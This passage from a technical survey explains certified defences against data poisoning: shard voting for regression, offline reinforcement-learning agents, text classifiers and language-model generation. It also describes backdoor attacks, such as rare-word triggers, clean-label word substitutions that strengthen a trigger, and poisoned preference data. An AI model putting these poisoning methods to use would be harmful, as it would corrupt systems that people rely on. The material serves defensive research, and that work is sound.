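Mohgaonkar and colleagues found that 10 shards did better than 1,000 on CIFAR-10, using networks trained with a regression loss. The pattern was stronger on MNIST, with a median of 356 label flips for 12 shards and 82 for 1,200. Each of the 12 models learns from about 5,000 digits, so a few flipped labels have little effect on it, whereas each of the 1,200 models learns from only 50.

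This depends on strong regularisation, a penalty during training that keeps the model from fitting individual labels too closely. The CIFAR-10 experiment above used a penalty of 100. When Mohgaonkar and colleagues reduced it to 0.01, the median radius grew almost in proportion to the number of shards. The trend reversed at a penalty between 1 and 5. A few flipped labels can easily change the vote of a weakly regularised model, so the worst-case vote assumption is close to the truth for such models.

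In some experiments, a single model trained on all the data did better than a vote among models trained on separate shards. On the digits 1 and 7, the single model still had a certified accuracy of almost 80% at a poisoning budget where the best vote had fallen to zero.

The comparison between few and many shards holds only within one type of model, since Levine and Feizi's label-flip defence had a larger median on MNIST too. The models are also simple. On CIFAR-10, the wide network had one hidden layer and no non-linear steps, so it was a linear classifier on features that another network had learned from the unlabelled images. The certificate is only approximate for a network of finite width w, because its output differs from that of the infinitely wide version by an amount that shrinks roughly as ln(w)/√w.

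Mohgaonkar and colleagues also tried ordinary finite-size linear classifiers, using an existing method that tracks how far flipped labels could shift a model's weights during training. The method gave much larger radii than the ordinary certificate, but it was so slow that they tested it only on CIFAR-10 with a few shards.

All of this is consistent with the tightness result of Jia and colleagues, which holds only when nothing is assumed about the base learner. Their proof relies on an artificial learner, which a defender rules out for a particular model by calculating that the model survives 40 flips.

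The larger radii do not cover attacks that insert new examples or alter images, because these change the similarities on which ScaLabelCert relies. Mohgaonkar and colleagues suggest that EnsembleCert could also cover attacks that make small changes to images without changing their labels. This would require calculating how many altered images each base model can withstand, and they describe doing so efficiently as an open problem.

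## Outputs other than image labels: numbers, actions and text categories

The proof behind shard voting rests on four premises, none of which is about images. The rule that assigns an example to a shard depends only on that example. Each base model trains without any influence from the other shards. The defender can count the models' answers as votes. The attacker's budget is measured in examples. Random subsamples need the same premises, with a random draw in place of the rule. If all four hold, a defender can certify a predicted price, a move in a game or the category of an email with much the same arithmetic as an image label.

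The size of the guarantee depends on how often base models agree when each is trained on only a small part of the data, and this varies widely between tasks. A linear model can learn to predict temperatures from about a hundred weather records, but a model trained on ten house sales learns little about prices.

### Checking the premises

| Task | One example | One vote |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a number | One record, such as a house and its sale price | Whether the number is within a chosen limit |
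| Choosing actions | One complete recording of an agent's behaviour | An action in the current state |
| Sorting texts | One text and its label | A category |

Any example stored as numbers is easy to assign to a shard. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) applies shard voting to agents that learn from recorded behaviour. For video games, it adds up the pixel values of every frame in a recording and uses the sum to pick a shard. For a driving simulator, where a state is a list of decimal numbers, it splits the 32-bit code of each number in half and adds up the halves. Each recording goes into a single shard, because if its steps were in different shards, one poisoned recording could corrupt several base models.

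Keeping the base models separate takes more care, because routine data preparation can connect them. Levine and Feizi had found such a link in a step that rescaled images. In *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) left out the common step of rescaling each feature by its mean and variance. However, they chose between two types of base model by their results on held-out validation data, which is safe only if the attacker cannot poison those data.

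Counting votes is simple when each answer is a category or an action from a short list. Numbers are harder, because seven models estimating the price of the same house will probably give seven different answers. Free text is harder still. With numbers and text, the defender first has to decide when two answers count as agreeing.

### Certifying a number

Suppose seven base models, each trained on its own shard of past sales, value a house at 180, 190, 195, 200, 210, 215 and 260 thousand dollars. If the defender reports the average, an attacker who controls one model can move the average as far as they like by making that model's prediction extreme enough. Hammoudeh and Lowd instead report the median, which here is 200 thousand dollars.

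An attacker who controls one model can move the median by at most one place in the sorted list. If the lowest model switches to a very high price, the median rises from 200 to 210. With two models the attacker can raise it to 215, and with three to 260. With four, the attacker can set the median to any value. The same applies downwards, so after two changes to the training data the valuation must still lie between 190 and 215.

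The defender can also fix a limit in advance and ask how many changes the prediction survives. Let S be the number of base models, which should be odd, and let v be the number of models that predict at most the upper limit. The median stays within the limit as long as more than half of the models do, so the radius is

R = v − (S + 1) / 2.

With an upper limit of 220, six of the seven models predict a value within the limit, so the radius is 6 − 4 = 2. For a lower limit, the defender counts the models that predict at least that value. If there is both an upper and a lower limit, the smaller of the two radii applies.

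This is the shard-voting formula for two labels. Each model in effect votes for "at most 220" or "more than 220", and the median is at most 220 exactly when most models vote for the first. Any voting defence with a certificate for two classes can therefore also certify numbers. Hammoudeh and Lowd adapt Levine and Feizi's shards, the overlapping shards of Finite Aggregation, and nearest-neighbour voting in this way. The budget counts insertions and deletions, so modifying a record counts as two changes.

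Earlier certified methods for regression typically assumed that the data followed a particular pattern, such as a linear one, or bounded only the average error. As far as Hammoudeh and Lowd know, their methods were the first to certify individual predictions without assumptions about the data distribution or model type.

### How well the median holds up

Hammoudeh and Lowd tested the method on five regression datasets. They counted a prediction as correct if it was within 15% of the true price for houses and diamonds, within three degrees Celsius for temperatures, and within three years for life expectancy. Certified accuracy is the share of test cases whose prediction is guaranteed to stay within that distance of the true value. The table gives their results for separate shards, using the largest number of shards tested on each dataset.

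| Dataset | Training records | Shards | Records per shard | Accuracy of one model on all the data | Certified accuracy at a budget of 1 | Certified accuracy at a larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, Ames | 2,600 | 251 | 10 | 90.4% | 63.1% | 37.1% at 40 |
| House prices, Austin | 12,000 | 701 | 17 | 71.3% | 43.9% | 25.3% at 80 |
| Life expectancy | 2,600 | 201 | 13 | 92.7% | 62.9% | 23.3% at 60 |
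| Diamond prices | 48,000 | 1,001 | 48 | 73.6% | 75.2% | 24.7% at 300 |
| Temperatures | 308,000 | 3,001 | 103 | 85.9% | 86.7% | 25.7% at 1,200 |

Splitting the data did not measurably reduce accuracy for diamonds and temperatures, where the base models were linear. The small apparent gains were well within the variation between trials, typically three to six percentage points. For houses and life expectancy, where the base models were collections of decision trees, accuracy fell by around 27 to 30 points. With only 25 shards of about 100 houses each, the Ames models still had a certified accuracy of 82.3% at a budget of one, falling to 57.4% at eight.

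Some of these budgets are a much larger share of the training set than those for colour photographs. Forty changes are about 1.5% of the Ames data, while Levine and Feizi's best median radius on CIFAR-10 was less than 0.02% of the training set.

Hammoudeh and Lowd argue that earlier researchers gave too little attention to the drawbacks of small shards. Most earlier tests used images, where a pre-trained network or distorted copies of the pictures can make up for missing data. Fewer such remedies exist for tables of house sales, though blending pairs of training records into new ones raised the accuracy of the tree-based ensembles by several percentage points.

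At the average sale price in the Ames test set, about $184,000, the tolerance allows a prediction to be wrong by more than $27,000 and still count as correct. A seller who poisons the data to add $15,000 to a valuation might therefore succeed without breaking the certificate. In practice, the defender does not know the true price and would have to set the limits around the prediction instead.

### Models that survive a deletion

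The formula for R assumes that changing one record is enough to control a base model. Mohgaonkar and colleagues relax that assumption for flipped labels, as Hammoudeh and Lowd did earlier for deletions. Hammoudeh and Lowd retrain each base model once for every record in its shard, leaving out a different record each time. If all the versions predict a price within the limit, an attacker must delete at least two records to push that model's prediction over it.

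In the example with seven valuations, the attacker has to push three models above 220 to move the median past it. If each of them takes two deletions, the attack takes six and the radius is 5 instead of 2. In general, the defender counts the changes to the training data needed to push each model past the threshold, adds up the smallest counts for as many models as the attacker needs, and subtracts 1.

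On the temperature data with 1,501 shards, the ordinary certificate cannot cover more than 750 changes. With the extra analysis, certified accuracy was still 56.5% at 1,000 deletions. On the Ames data with 251 shards, certified accuracy at a budget of 60 was 15.3% with or without the analysis, presumably because leaving out one house in ten changes a model's prediction too often.

A certificate against deletions alone can also protect against inserted poison, because the defender can calculate it on the training data in hand, including any poison. Deleting the inserted records from those data gives back the clean set, so a certificate against that many deletions also covers the insertions.

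The obstacle is the amount of training. Checking the effect of deleting each record requires training one extra model per record, or about 308,000 models for the temperature data. That is feasible for small linear models but not for large neural networks. To check every pair of deletions, the number of models would grow with the square of the number of records.

### Voting with neighbours instead of models

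A defender can also take the median price of the most similar houses, without training any models. If the number of neighbours is fixed, each inserted house can push one out, and the formula for R applies, counting neighbours instead of models. If the neighbourhood is every house within a certain distance, an insertion adds a price but removes none, so it shifts the median half as far. With T neighbours, of which v have prices within the limit, the radius becomes 2v − T − 1. For seven neighbours, six of them within the limit, the radius is 4 instead of 2.

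Hammoudeh and Lowd fixed the number of neighbours at about half the training set. On the Ames data, the predictions were right for only 54.3% of the houses, but certified accuracy was still 40.1% at 80 changes, compared with 0.2% for the method using 251 shards. The median of so many neighbours is hard to move, but it also depends little on the particular house.

### Certifying a single action

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns which actions earn the most reward. In offline reinforcement learning, it learns from recordings of earlier behaviour instead of by trial and error. Each recording, called a trajectory, lists the states an agent encountered, the actions it took and the rewards it received. An attacker who can add recordings to the training set can poison it.

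Wu and colleagues measure the attacker's budget in whole recordings. Adding or removing a recording counts as one change, and replacing one counts as two, however many of its steps the attacker altered. The defender divides the recordings into shards, trains one base model on each shard, and has the models vote on each action.

Suppose ten models control a car approaching a pedestrian. Six vote to brake, three to keep the same speed and one to change lane, and braking wins any tie. The lead is three votes, so the radius is 1, as it would be for a classifier with the same votes. This certificate covers only the action in that state. It also holds only if the state is genuine, so it does not cover a trigger that someone has placed in the car's view.

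Some states are much easier to attack than others. In Pong, most moves hardly matter while the ball is far away, but one wrong move as it reaches the paddle loses the point. If the base models disagree at such a moment, a small amount of poison may be enough to change the move. Wu and colleagues therefore also count the models' votes from the last few states when choosing the current action.

In one example, six models choose between two actions. At the current state they split three to three, the first action wins the tie, and the radius is zero. Over the last seven states, the first action has 36 votes and the second has 6. A captured model that always voted for the first action can switch all seven of its votes, which narrows the lead of 30 by 14. The first action therefore still wins if two models are captured, so the radius is 2.

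A third rule chooses how many states to include at each step by picking the number that gives the largest average lead. This avoids fixing the number in advance, but it lets an attacker influence the choice. In the same example, two captured models are enough to make the rule use only the current state and to decide the vote there, so the radius is 1.

### The price of looking back

Counting old votes helps only if the right action usually stays the same from one moment to the next. Wu and colleagues tested the three rules on two Atari games, Freeway and Breakout, and on Highway, a driving simulator. Each rule combined the votes of 50 base models trained with DQN, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The table gives the average reward over 20 runs without poisoning.

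| Task | One model trained on all the data | Vote at the current state | Vote over the last four states | Vote over one to five states, chosen at each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 12.00 | 10.95 | 11.65 | 11.90 |
| Breakout | 97.60 | 60.25 | 14.95 | 45.00 |
| Highway | 28.90 | 29.05 | 13.43 | 22.51 |

In Freeway, good actions tend to stay the same from step to step, and counting votes from earlier states did no harm. In Breakout and Highway, it made the agent much worse. The Highway agent earned less than half its usual reward when it counted votes from four states. The Breakout figures are noisy, with a standard deviation of 117 for the single model, but the fall from 60 to 15 is large.

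The certificates followed the same pattern. Voting on earlier states as well as the current one increased the share of actions the defender could certify in Freeway, while voting on the current state alone was often better in the other two tasks. More shards generally gave larger radii. QR-DQN and C51, two newer algorithms that predict a range of possible rewards, produced base models that agreed with each other more than those trained with DQN.

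With 50 shards, even a unanimous vote survives at most 25 added or removed recordings, or 12 replaced ones. How much protection this gives depends on how many recordings one person can contribute.

### When one action changes everything after it

If poisoning makes a self-driving car keep its speed instead of braking, the car reaches a state it would never have entered otherwise. The certificates the defender calculated for the rest of the original drive therefore concern states that may never occur. By contrast, a classifier's mistake on one email does not affect the next.

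If every action in a drive has a certified radius of at least 2, two changes to the training data cannot alter the drive, provided the surroundings always respond to the same actions in the same way. In a long drive, though, some action will probably have a radius of zero. The defender then has to work out what would happen after each action that the attacker could cause.

For the simple vote, Wu and colleagues work out exactly which actions those are. An attacker with a budget of r can add up to r votes to an action *a*, and has to take them from other actions. Write v_a for the votes that *a* has now and v_b for those of a rival *b*. The rival must lose enough votes to fall behind v_a + r, so the attacker can make *a* win if

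the sum over all rivals *b* of max(v_b − v_a − r + t, 0) is at most r,

where t is 1 if *b* would win a tie with *a*, and 0 otherwise.

Of the ten models, six voted to brake, three to keep speed and one to change lane. In this example, keeping speed wins a tie with changing lane. With a budget of 1, braking is the only possible action. With a budget of 2, the attacker can move two votes from braking to keeping speed, which then wins by five to four. With a budget of 3, the attacker can also make changing lane win by moving three votes to it from braking, which gives it four votes and leaves the other two actions with three each.

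The defender can now simulate the drive as a tree. At each state, the tree branches into every action the attacker could cause with a given budget, and the models vote again in each new state. The lowest total reward on any path through the tree is a guaranteed minimum for that budget. The search starts with a budget of zero, which allows only one path. It then raises the budget to the next value that makes another action possible at some state, and explores the new branches.

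This method works only if each action leads to one known next state. Wu and colleagues assume a fixed starting point and an environment without randomness, and real traffic has neither. The tree can also grow very quickly, so they certified total reward only over short runs of 400 steps in Freeway, 75 in Breakout and 30 in Highway.

The guaranteed reward may also be lower than any real attack could make it, because the search lets the attacker control a different set of models at every step. A real attacker must choose one poisoned training set for the whole drive, as for a whole batch of emails.

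When the vote includes earlier states, finding the exact set of possible actions becomes NP-complete, so no fast general method is known. Wu and colleagues instead use a larger set that is sure to include every possible action. The guarantee remains valid, but the extra branches may lower it further.

Agents also tolerated the most poison in Freeway in these tests. QR-DQN and C51 almost always gave higher guaranteed rewards than DQN, and 50 shards gave better guarantees than 30. Taking earlier states into account helped in Freeway but not in the other two tasks.

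### Text categories

The original proof applies unchanged to text classification, because a spam filter also chooses from a short list of labels. Hammoudeh and Lowd's experiments included Spambase, a spam dataset that describes each email by 57 numbers. They divided about 4,100 training emails among 301 linear models, roughly 14 each. Certified accuracy was 83.1% at a budget of one change, 65.1% at 45 changes and 30.4% at 90 changes, or more than 2% of the training set. A single model trained on all the emails had an accuracy of 87.5%.

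Nearest-neighbour voting had a much larger certified radius, with a certified accuracy of 58.3% at 180 changes, but most of that radius probably comes from a vote that hardly depends on the email. Its accuracy at a budget of one change was only 64.0%. A filter that let every email through would have done almost as well, since about 61% of the training emails were not spam.

Modern text classifiers usually start from a pre-trained language model, which greatly reduces the data each shard needs. Gupta and Krishna (2023), in *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems*, fine-tuned BERT, a pre-trained language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. A single model trained on 60,614 sentences was 95.3% accurate, and a vote among 100 models, each trained on about 600 sentences, was almost 88% accurate. Accuracy fell far less than on ImageNet,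 where Wang and Feizi trained their models from scratch.

As with images, the benefit comes with the assumption that nobody poisoned the pre-trained model.

### An experiment with text backdoors

Gupta and Krishna measured how well shard voting stops actual backdoor attacks on text, but they did not calculate certificates. The attacker wanted any text containing a trigger, a rare string of letters such as "cf", to be classified as positive or as not spam.

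When the attacker could flip labels, fewer than 300 poisoned film reviews were enough for a success rate of 100%. A clean-label attack, which adds the trigger only to reviews that really are positive, took close to 3,000, because the model can learn to recognise those reviews from their ordinary words without relying much on the trigger.

Gupta and Krishna found a way to do it with about a fifth as many. They replaced a few words in each positive review so that an existing classifier mistook it for a negative one, although its meaning was still positive. For example, they changed "extravagant confidence" to "extreme confidence". The ordinary words in these reviews are weaker evidence for the positive label, so a model trained on them learns to rely on the trigger.

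They tested shard voting against this attack, along with a variant called Soft-DPA. After the base models have voted on every training text, the variant trains one new model on all the texts, using the vote shares as labels. If 70 of 100 models classify a review as positive, the new model is trained to give "positive" a probability of 70%. Only the new model is then needed to make predictions, so they take much less compute.

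The next table gives the results for the improved clean-label attack. MNLI is the task of classifying whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Enron is a collection of emails used for spam detection.

| Defence | Film reviews: accuracy / attack success | MNLI: accuracy / attack success | Enron: accuracy / attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% / 100% | 84.3% / 100% | 99.4% / 99.9% |
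| Shard voting, few shards | 93.5% / 77.1% | 82.3% / 52.7% | 96.9% / 62.5% |
| Shard voting, many shards | 87.9% / 16.9% | 78.3% / 10.7% | 95.9% / 12.6% |
| Soft-DPA, few shards | 94.3% / 83.7% | 83.8% / 81.2% | 97.9% / 67.4% |
| Soft-DPA, many shards | 88.1% / 13.3% | 79.6% / 10.4% | 96.2% / 11.3% |

"Few" means five shards for film reviews and emails and two for MNLI, while "many" means 100 and 20. With many shards, Soft-DPA removed most of the attack's effect on film reviews. It misclassified about 12% of ordinary reviews, so the attack's 13.3% success rate may consist mainly of mistakes that Soft-DPA would have made without the attack. On the Enron emails it misclassified fewer than 4%, so the attack's 11.3% success rate suggests that some of the backdoor survived. Against the simpler clean-label attack, Soft-DPA did about equally well on film reviews and MNLI. Gupta and Krishna did not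 test the defences against that attack on the emails, because the attack needed more than 10,000 poisoned examples and ruined the classifier's accuracy.

These attacks used far more poison than shard voting can certify against. Even a unanimous vote among 100 models is certified against at most 50 inserted examples, and the attack on film reviews needed several hundred. The poison must have reached most of the shards, but each shard may have held too few poisoned examples for its base model to learn the trigger, as in Wang and Feizi's tests on images.

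Gupta and Krishna recommend Soft-DPA over the ordinary vote because it was slightly more accurate and needs only one model to make predictions. A defender who wants a guarantee should keep the vote, because the final model in Soft-DPA trains on every text, including all the poisoned ones. One added text could in principle change the final model's answer to anything, so the worst-case assumption about votes no longer gives a bound on the damage.

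They also tried nearest-neighbour voting, using a pre-trained network to measure how similar two texts are. It was about 85% to 89% accurate on film reviews but no more than 50% on MNLI. In MNLI, two pairs of sentences can be about the same subject even if the sentences in one pair agree and those in the other contradict each other. Chen and colleagues had this kind of task in mind when they objected that similar inputs need not have the same label.

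A much simpler defence, translating all the training and test texts into another language and back, worked nearly as well as shard voting on MNLI. It removed many of the triggers, with an accuracy of 83.2% and an attack success rate of 11.4%. On film reviews, the attack success rate was still 35.8%. An attacker who knows about the translation could look for a trigger that survives it.

### Dividing words instead of examples

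A backdoor attacker may need hundreds of poisoned texts but only one unusual word. TextGuard, a defence by Pei and colleagues (2023), uses this by dividing words into groups instead of dividing examples into shards. Each base model receives only the words from its own group, both in the training texts and in the text it classifies.

Suppose there are nine groups and the trigger is "cf". That word belongs to one group, so the other eight models never receive it, even if the attacker has added it to every email in the training set. A trigger made of e different words can affect at most e groups. If the labels are correct, such a trigger therefore cannot overturn a lead of more than 2e votes, no matter where or how often the attacker inserts the words.

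The budget now counts words in the trigger instead of training examples, so the guarantee may not cover a trigger that consists of a writing style or an unusual sentence structure, which may alter words in most of the groups. Dividing the words also does not protect against flipped labels, because every model receives the label of a poisoned email along with its share of the words. Flipped labels therefore require a further defence.

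The base models also have to work with incomplete sentences. If "not" and "good" fall into different groups, no single model can tell that a review says "not good". More groups allow a larger lead, so the defence can withstand longer triggers, but each model then sees fewer of the text's words.

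## Certifying that generated text does not change

Every certificate so far covers a single output, such as a label, a price or an action. A language model's answer is a sequence of tokens, each of which depends on the ones before it. In their February 2026 paper, Ghitu and Wicker treat the choice of each token as a classification in which every token in the vocabulary is a possible label, so the formula for shard voting can certify any single token. They call an answer stable under a given poisoning budget if none of its tokens changes, and proving stability takes more than a certificate for each token.

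### Why separate certificates fail

Suppose a shop trains 20 base models on separate shards of its customer-service records. A customer asks "Can I return these shoes?" The models vote on the answer one token at a time, and it begins "Yes, within 30 days". In the table, the winning token also wins ties, and a modified example counts as two changes.

| Token | Votes for it | Votes for the runner-up | Changes this vote survives | Smallest number so far |
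|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 14 | 4 (You) | 5 | 5 |
| , | 17 | 3 (a dash) | 7 | 5 |
| within | 13 | 5 (you) | 4 | 4 |
| 30 | 20 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| days | 20 | 0 | 10 | 4 |

The vote for "30" is unanimous and survives ten changes, but an attacker who captures only five models can get rid of "30" by changing the word before it from "within" to "you". The models then have to continue from "Yes, you", where the natural next word is "have". The certificate for "30" was correct, but it applied only to the vote that follows "Yes, within", which no longer takes place. Wu and colleagues encountered the same problem with agents.

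### The weakest vote sets the radius

Ghitu and Wicker's solution is to give every model the winning token after each vote. All the models then continue from that token, including those that voted for something else. In the example, the four models that would have begun with "You" must vote on what comes after "Yes".

Let y_1, …, y_L be the first L tokens of the answer. Let r_i be the number of changes to the training data that the vote on y_i can withstand when the text before it is y_1, …, y_(i−1), and let R be the smallest of r_1, …, r_L. Then no attack that makes at most R changes can alter any of the L tokens.

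The proof is by induction. When the models vote on the first token, their only input is the prompt, which is the same before and after the attack. At most R of them have different training data, and y_1 still wins if up to r_1 votes change. Since r_1 is at least R, y_1 wins again. Suppose the first i − 1 tokens are unchanged. Every model then receives the same text as before the attack. The models with unchanged shards cast the same votes, and at most R others can switch. Since r_i is at least R, y_i wins again. Repeating this step covers all L tokens.

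In the example, R is 4 for the whole five-token answer and 5 for its first two tokens, "Yes" and the comma. Against a budget of 5, the certified prefix is therefore those two tokens.

The attacker doesn't have to divide the changes between tokens, because a captured model stays captured for the whole answer. For the same reason, R cannot be any larger under the worst-case vote assumption. An attacker who can make one more change than the weakest vote survives can capture enough models to change that token, let them vote as usual until they reach it, and then switch their votes. The short proof in Ghitu and Wicker's paper shows only that changing the weakest token changes the answer. The induction is needed to show that no attack with fewer changes can succeed.

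The theorem guarantees nothing beyond the certified prefix, even if the later votes are unanimous. In principle, the defender could follow every answer the attacker might cause, as Wu and colleagues do with their tree of actions, but the tree grows much faster for text. Suppose the two models that voted for neither "within" nor "you" voted for "but". With five changes, the attacker can replace "within" only with "you", and with six they can also choose "but". With seven, a token that had received no votes can win seven to six, so the attacker can pick any of about 50,000 tokens.

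### Voting on whole phrases

Voting token by token is slow because no model can start on the next token until all of them have voted on the current one. A 25-token answer takes 25 rounds. Ghitu and Wicker therefore also let each model generate a phrase of m tokens on its own and vote for the phrase as a unit. With m = 5, the same answer takes five rounds. Each phrase counts as one label, so the radius formula and the induction still apply.

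The models now have to agree on all five tokens at once. Left to themselves, the 20 models in the shop example might write:

| First five tokens | Votes |
|---|---|
| Yes, within 30 days | 6 |
| Yes, you have 30 | 5 |
| You can, within 30 | 4 |
| Yes – within 30 days | 3 |
| No, all sales are | 2 |

Eighteen of the 20 models give the customer the same information, and token voting gave the answer a radius of 4. The phrase vote is only six to five, so one inserted example can reverse it and the radius is zero.

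Scattered votes can also help the defender. Suppose 15 models write the same phrase, and the other five all begin with "No" but continue in five different ways. The phrase wins by 15 votes to 1, which gives a radius of 7. In a token vote, the first token would win by 15 votes to 5, which gives a radius of only 5. Ghitu and Wicker suggest phrases of 5 to 20 tokens as a compromise, and warn that votes are split among too many different answers when each model writes its whole answer.

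Ghitu and Wicker tested five-token phrases on two models, for answers of up to 25 tokens. The first two phrases had guarantees similar to those from token voting, and the next three were much more robust. They read the answers and found that the models tended to produce stock sentences, such as an apology for being unable to help. They add that small shards make this more likely. Some of the extra robustness therefore comes from less informative answers.

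Agreement on whole answers is even harder to reach. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a separate model on each supplier's data and generate text from what the models agree on, but they give no certificate. In one test, two suppliers' data both taught the models to end with a joke, but each also taught its own opening word. Requiring agreement on each token removed the opening words and kept the joke in 305 of 320 answers. For comparison, they tested a method from Kalai, Kalai and Zamir's *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) that accepts or rejects whole answers, and it abstained on every request.

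Narang and colleagues also let differently worded continuations support each other if their meanings are similar. When one model introduced its joke with "Joke:" and the other with "Humor:", this raised the number of answers with a joke from 5 to 111 out of 128. The method is hard to include in a certificate because a poisoned model could add support for a token in every other model's predictions, so one poisoned example could affect more than one vote.

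To avoid running several models for every token, they trained a single new model on the agreed answers, and it kept the joke almost as often. In a certified defence, the new model would be safe only if the attacker could not alter the prompts and the vote for every token in the thousands of answers it learned from was strong enough to certify.

### Sampling above temperature zero

The induction assumes that a model with an unchanged shard casts the same vote before and after the attack. At temperature zero, a language model always picks its most likely token. Above zero, it draws a token at random, and a higher temperature gives the less likely tokens a better chance. Ghitu and Wicker measured stability at a temperature of 0.25.

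Suppose each of 20 models gives token A a probability of 60% and token B 40%. A temperature of 0.25 raises these probabilities to the fourth power and rescales them, so each model votes for A about 84% of the time. In about one run in seven, A receives at least 19 votes, and the formula gives a radius of at least nine. If an attacker then makes nine of the models vote for B, the other 11 still have the same training data, but they sample their votes again, and B wins about 56% of the time.

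The appendices to Ghitu and Wicker's paper list the training settings for each model, but no fixed seed for the draws and no error allowance like the one for random subsamples. Without one of these, the published figures describe only the votes that were drawn and are not strict certificates. The low temperature limits the problem to fairly close choices. If a model gives A 90% and B 10% before the temperature is applied, it votes for A more than 99.9% of the time.

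One solution is to fix the random seed for sampling tokens and treat it as part of the model, as Levine and Feizi did with the seeds for training. SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, can generate its random numbers from a seed. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the same input and seed then always give the same token. If the attacker cannot influence the seed, each vote depends on only one shard, and the certificate holds for that seed. A second answer generated with a new seed needs a new certificate.

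Giving all the models the same random numbers would also make them agree more often, and each vote would still depend on only one shard. *Hot PATE* (Cohen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2023) does this to protect privacy, in a system that also trains models on separate parts of the data and has them vote on each token. If ten next tokens are equally good and 20 models draw independently, each token gets about two votes. With shared random numbers, models with identical probabilities always choose the same token. If two models' probabilities have a total variation distance of δ, they agree with probability (1 − δ)/(1 + δ), which is 82% for δ = 0.1.

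The defender could instead limit the probability of a bad answer. The algorithm of Kalai and colleagues draws a candidate answer from a randomly chosen model and is more likely to reject it if some of the other models give it a low probability. With 20 shards and a budget of 3, at least 17 models are clean. If the algorithm abstains after ten rejections, the chance of any given kind of bad answer is at most ten times its average chance among those 17. This guarantee holds when answers are sampled at random, but it does not prevent poisoning from changing the wording. The algorithm may also abstain often, because even clean models may give very different probabilities to the same text.

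Temperature zero does not guarantee identical votes either. Processors round numbers as they add them, so the sum can depend on the order of addition, which can vary with how many other requests they are handling. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that even a model that always picks the most likely token can give different answers from run to run.

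In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty had a small model make 32,640 next-token choices, first with each text on its own and then in batches of 32. With a common 16-bit number format, 320 choices (about 1%) changed. With 32-bit numbers, none did. In a run with another 16-bit format, all 62 changes occurred where the model's two highest scores were less than 0.05 apart. Such changes are rare for any one token, but a long text is more likely to contain one. Before any attempt to reduce them, 53.8% of the answers to a set of maths problems differed somewhere between single and batched runs.

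When the vote margin is large, a few of these changes usually won't affect the result, but a strict certificate has to allow for them. SGLang has a mode in which results don't depend on the batch, and LMSYS measured an average slowdown of about 34% when using it. Alternatively, the defender could count every model with a near-tie as already captured, which reduces the radius for that token by one for each such model. This approach would rely on a measured but unproven limit on the rounding error.

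### How much text the certificates cover

Ghitu and Wicker tested stability after preference training on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of paired answers to the same prompts. They split it into 20 shards and used DPO to train base models from OLMo-1B, Gemma2-2B and Qwen1.5-4B. They assume that the attacker can change only the preference data. Each base model trained for 250 steps, so the 20 together used as many steps as a single model trained for 5,000.

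With OLMo-1B, plain shard voting certified the first token for 94.64% of prompts against one change and 45.54% against nine. The average certified prefix fell from 6.14 tokens to 0.50. Nine changes is close to the limit for 20 shards, because at least 19 of the models must agree on a token. Among prompts whose first token was certified against nine changes, the certified prefix averaged only about 1.1 tokens.

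The table shows the results at one, five and nine changes.

| Model and certificate | First token certified (1 / 5 / 9 changes) | Average certified prefix in tokens (1 / 5 / 9 changes) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B, plain vote | 94.6% / 70.2% / 45.5% | 6.14 / 1.44 / 0.50 |
| OLMo-1B, run-off | 100% / 96.3% / 62.0% | 8.09 / 3.65 / 0.80 |
| OLMo-1B, batch | 95.1% / 71.6% / 46.3% | 7.28 / 1.83 / 0.51 |
| Gemma2-2B, plain vote | 86.3% / 45.2% / 9.6% | 5.75 / 1.26 / 0.25 |
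| Gemma2-2B, run-off | 100% / 90.6% / 42.4% | 8.31 / 3.18 / 0.78 |
| Gemma2-2B, batch | 88.4% / 54.4% / 9.4% | 6.95 / 1.64 / 0.25 |
| Qwen1.5-4B, plain vote | 91.8% / 67.4% / 22.5% | 6.30 / 2.08 / 0.45 |
| Qwen1.5-4B, run-off | 100% / 94.8% / 53.9% | 7.96 / 4.52 / 1.30 |
| Qwen1.5-4B, batch | 93.0% / 70.0% / 22.1% | 7.49 / 2.45 / 0.44 |

The largest gains came from the run-off that Rezaei and colleagues designed for image classifiers, in which every model chooses between the two most popular tokens. It raised the share of certified first tokens by up to 46 percentage points, whereas on image benchmarks it raised certified accuracy by less than five points. The gain is probably larger for text because an answer can begin in several reasonable ways, so more votes go to losing tokens and can be reassigned in the run-off. Even so, the average certified prefix at nine changes was at most 1.3 tokens.

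Ghitu and Wicker's batch certificate adapts Chen and colleagues' collective certificate to groups of 100 prompts. With one change, it lengthened the average prefix by just over one token, and with nine it made almost no difference. They certify each token position across the batch and combine the results into an expected length, which they call a proxy. An attack may change some answers at the first token and others at the third, so strong results at each position do not prove that the same answers stay intact throughout.

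At nine changes, the batch certificate for Gemma2-2B and Qwen1.5-4B covers slightly fewer first tokens than the plain vote does. That should be impossible on the same prompts, because any token certified on its own is also certified in a batch. Perhaps the prompts were different, or the solver stopped before it found the exact answer.

The printed formula for batches needs correcting. It allows the attacker to capture only models that already vote for the runner-up, whereas the accompanying proof correctly excludes those models. It also covers only the case where the runner-up becomes the new winner. Chen and colleagues check every rival, which matters because capturing a model that votes for the runner-up can help a third token.

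The paper is inconsistent about how the models voted. The main text describes a vote on each token in turn, but according to an appendix, each model generates its answer only once, for stability, and the system stores it. If the votes came from these stored answers, the models did not continue from the same winning tokens. The count at each position would still be valid, even without the induction, because each stored answer depends on only one shard. But the winning tokens might join parts of different sentences. Models that share a prefix would probably agree more often, so voting token by token might give longer certified prefixes.

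High stability may also mean that the models learned little from their shards. All the base models of one type start from the same weights, and if training barely changes those weights, the models will agree whatever the preference data contain. OLMo-1B, which had the most stable first tokens under the plain vote, was trained at a fifth of the learning rate used for the other two models. Ghitu and Wicker do not report how good the voted answers were in this experiment, so it is hard to judge how much usefulness was lost in exchange for stability.

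### Harmless rewording

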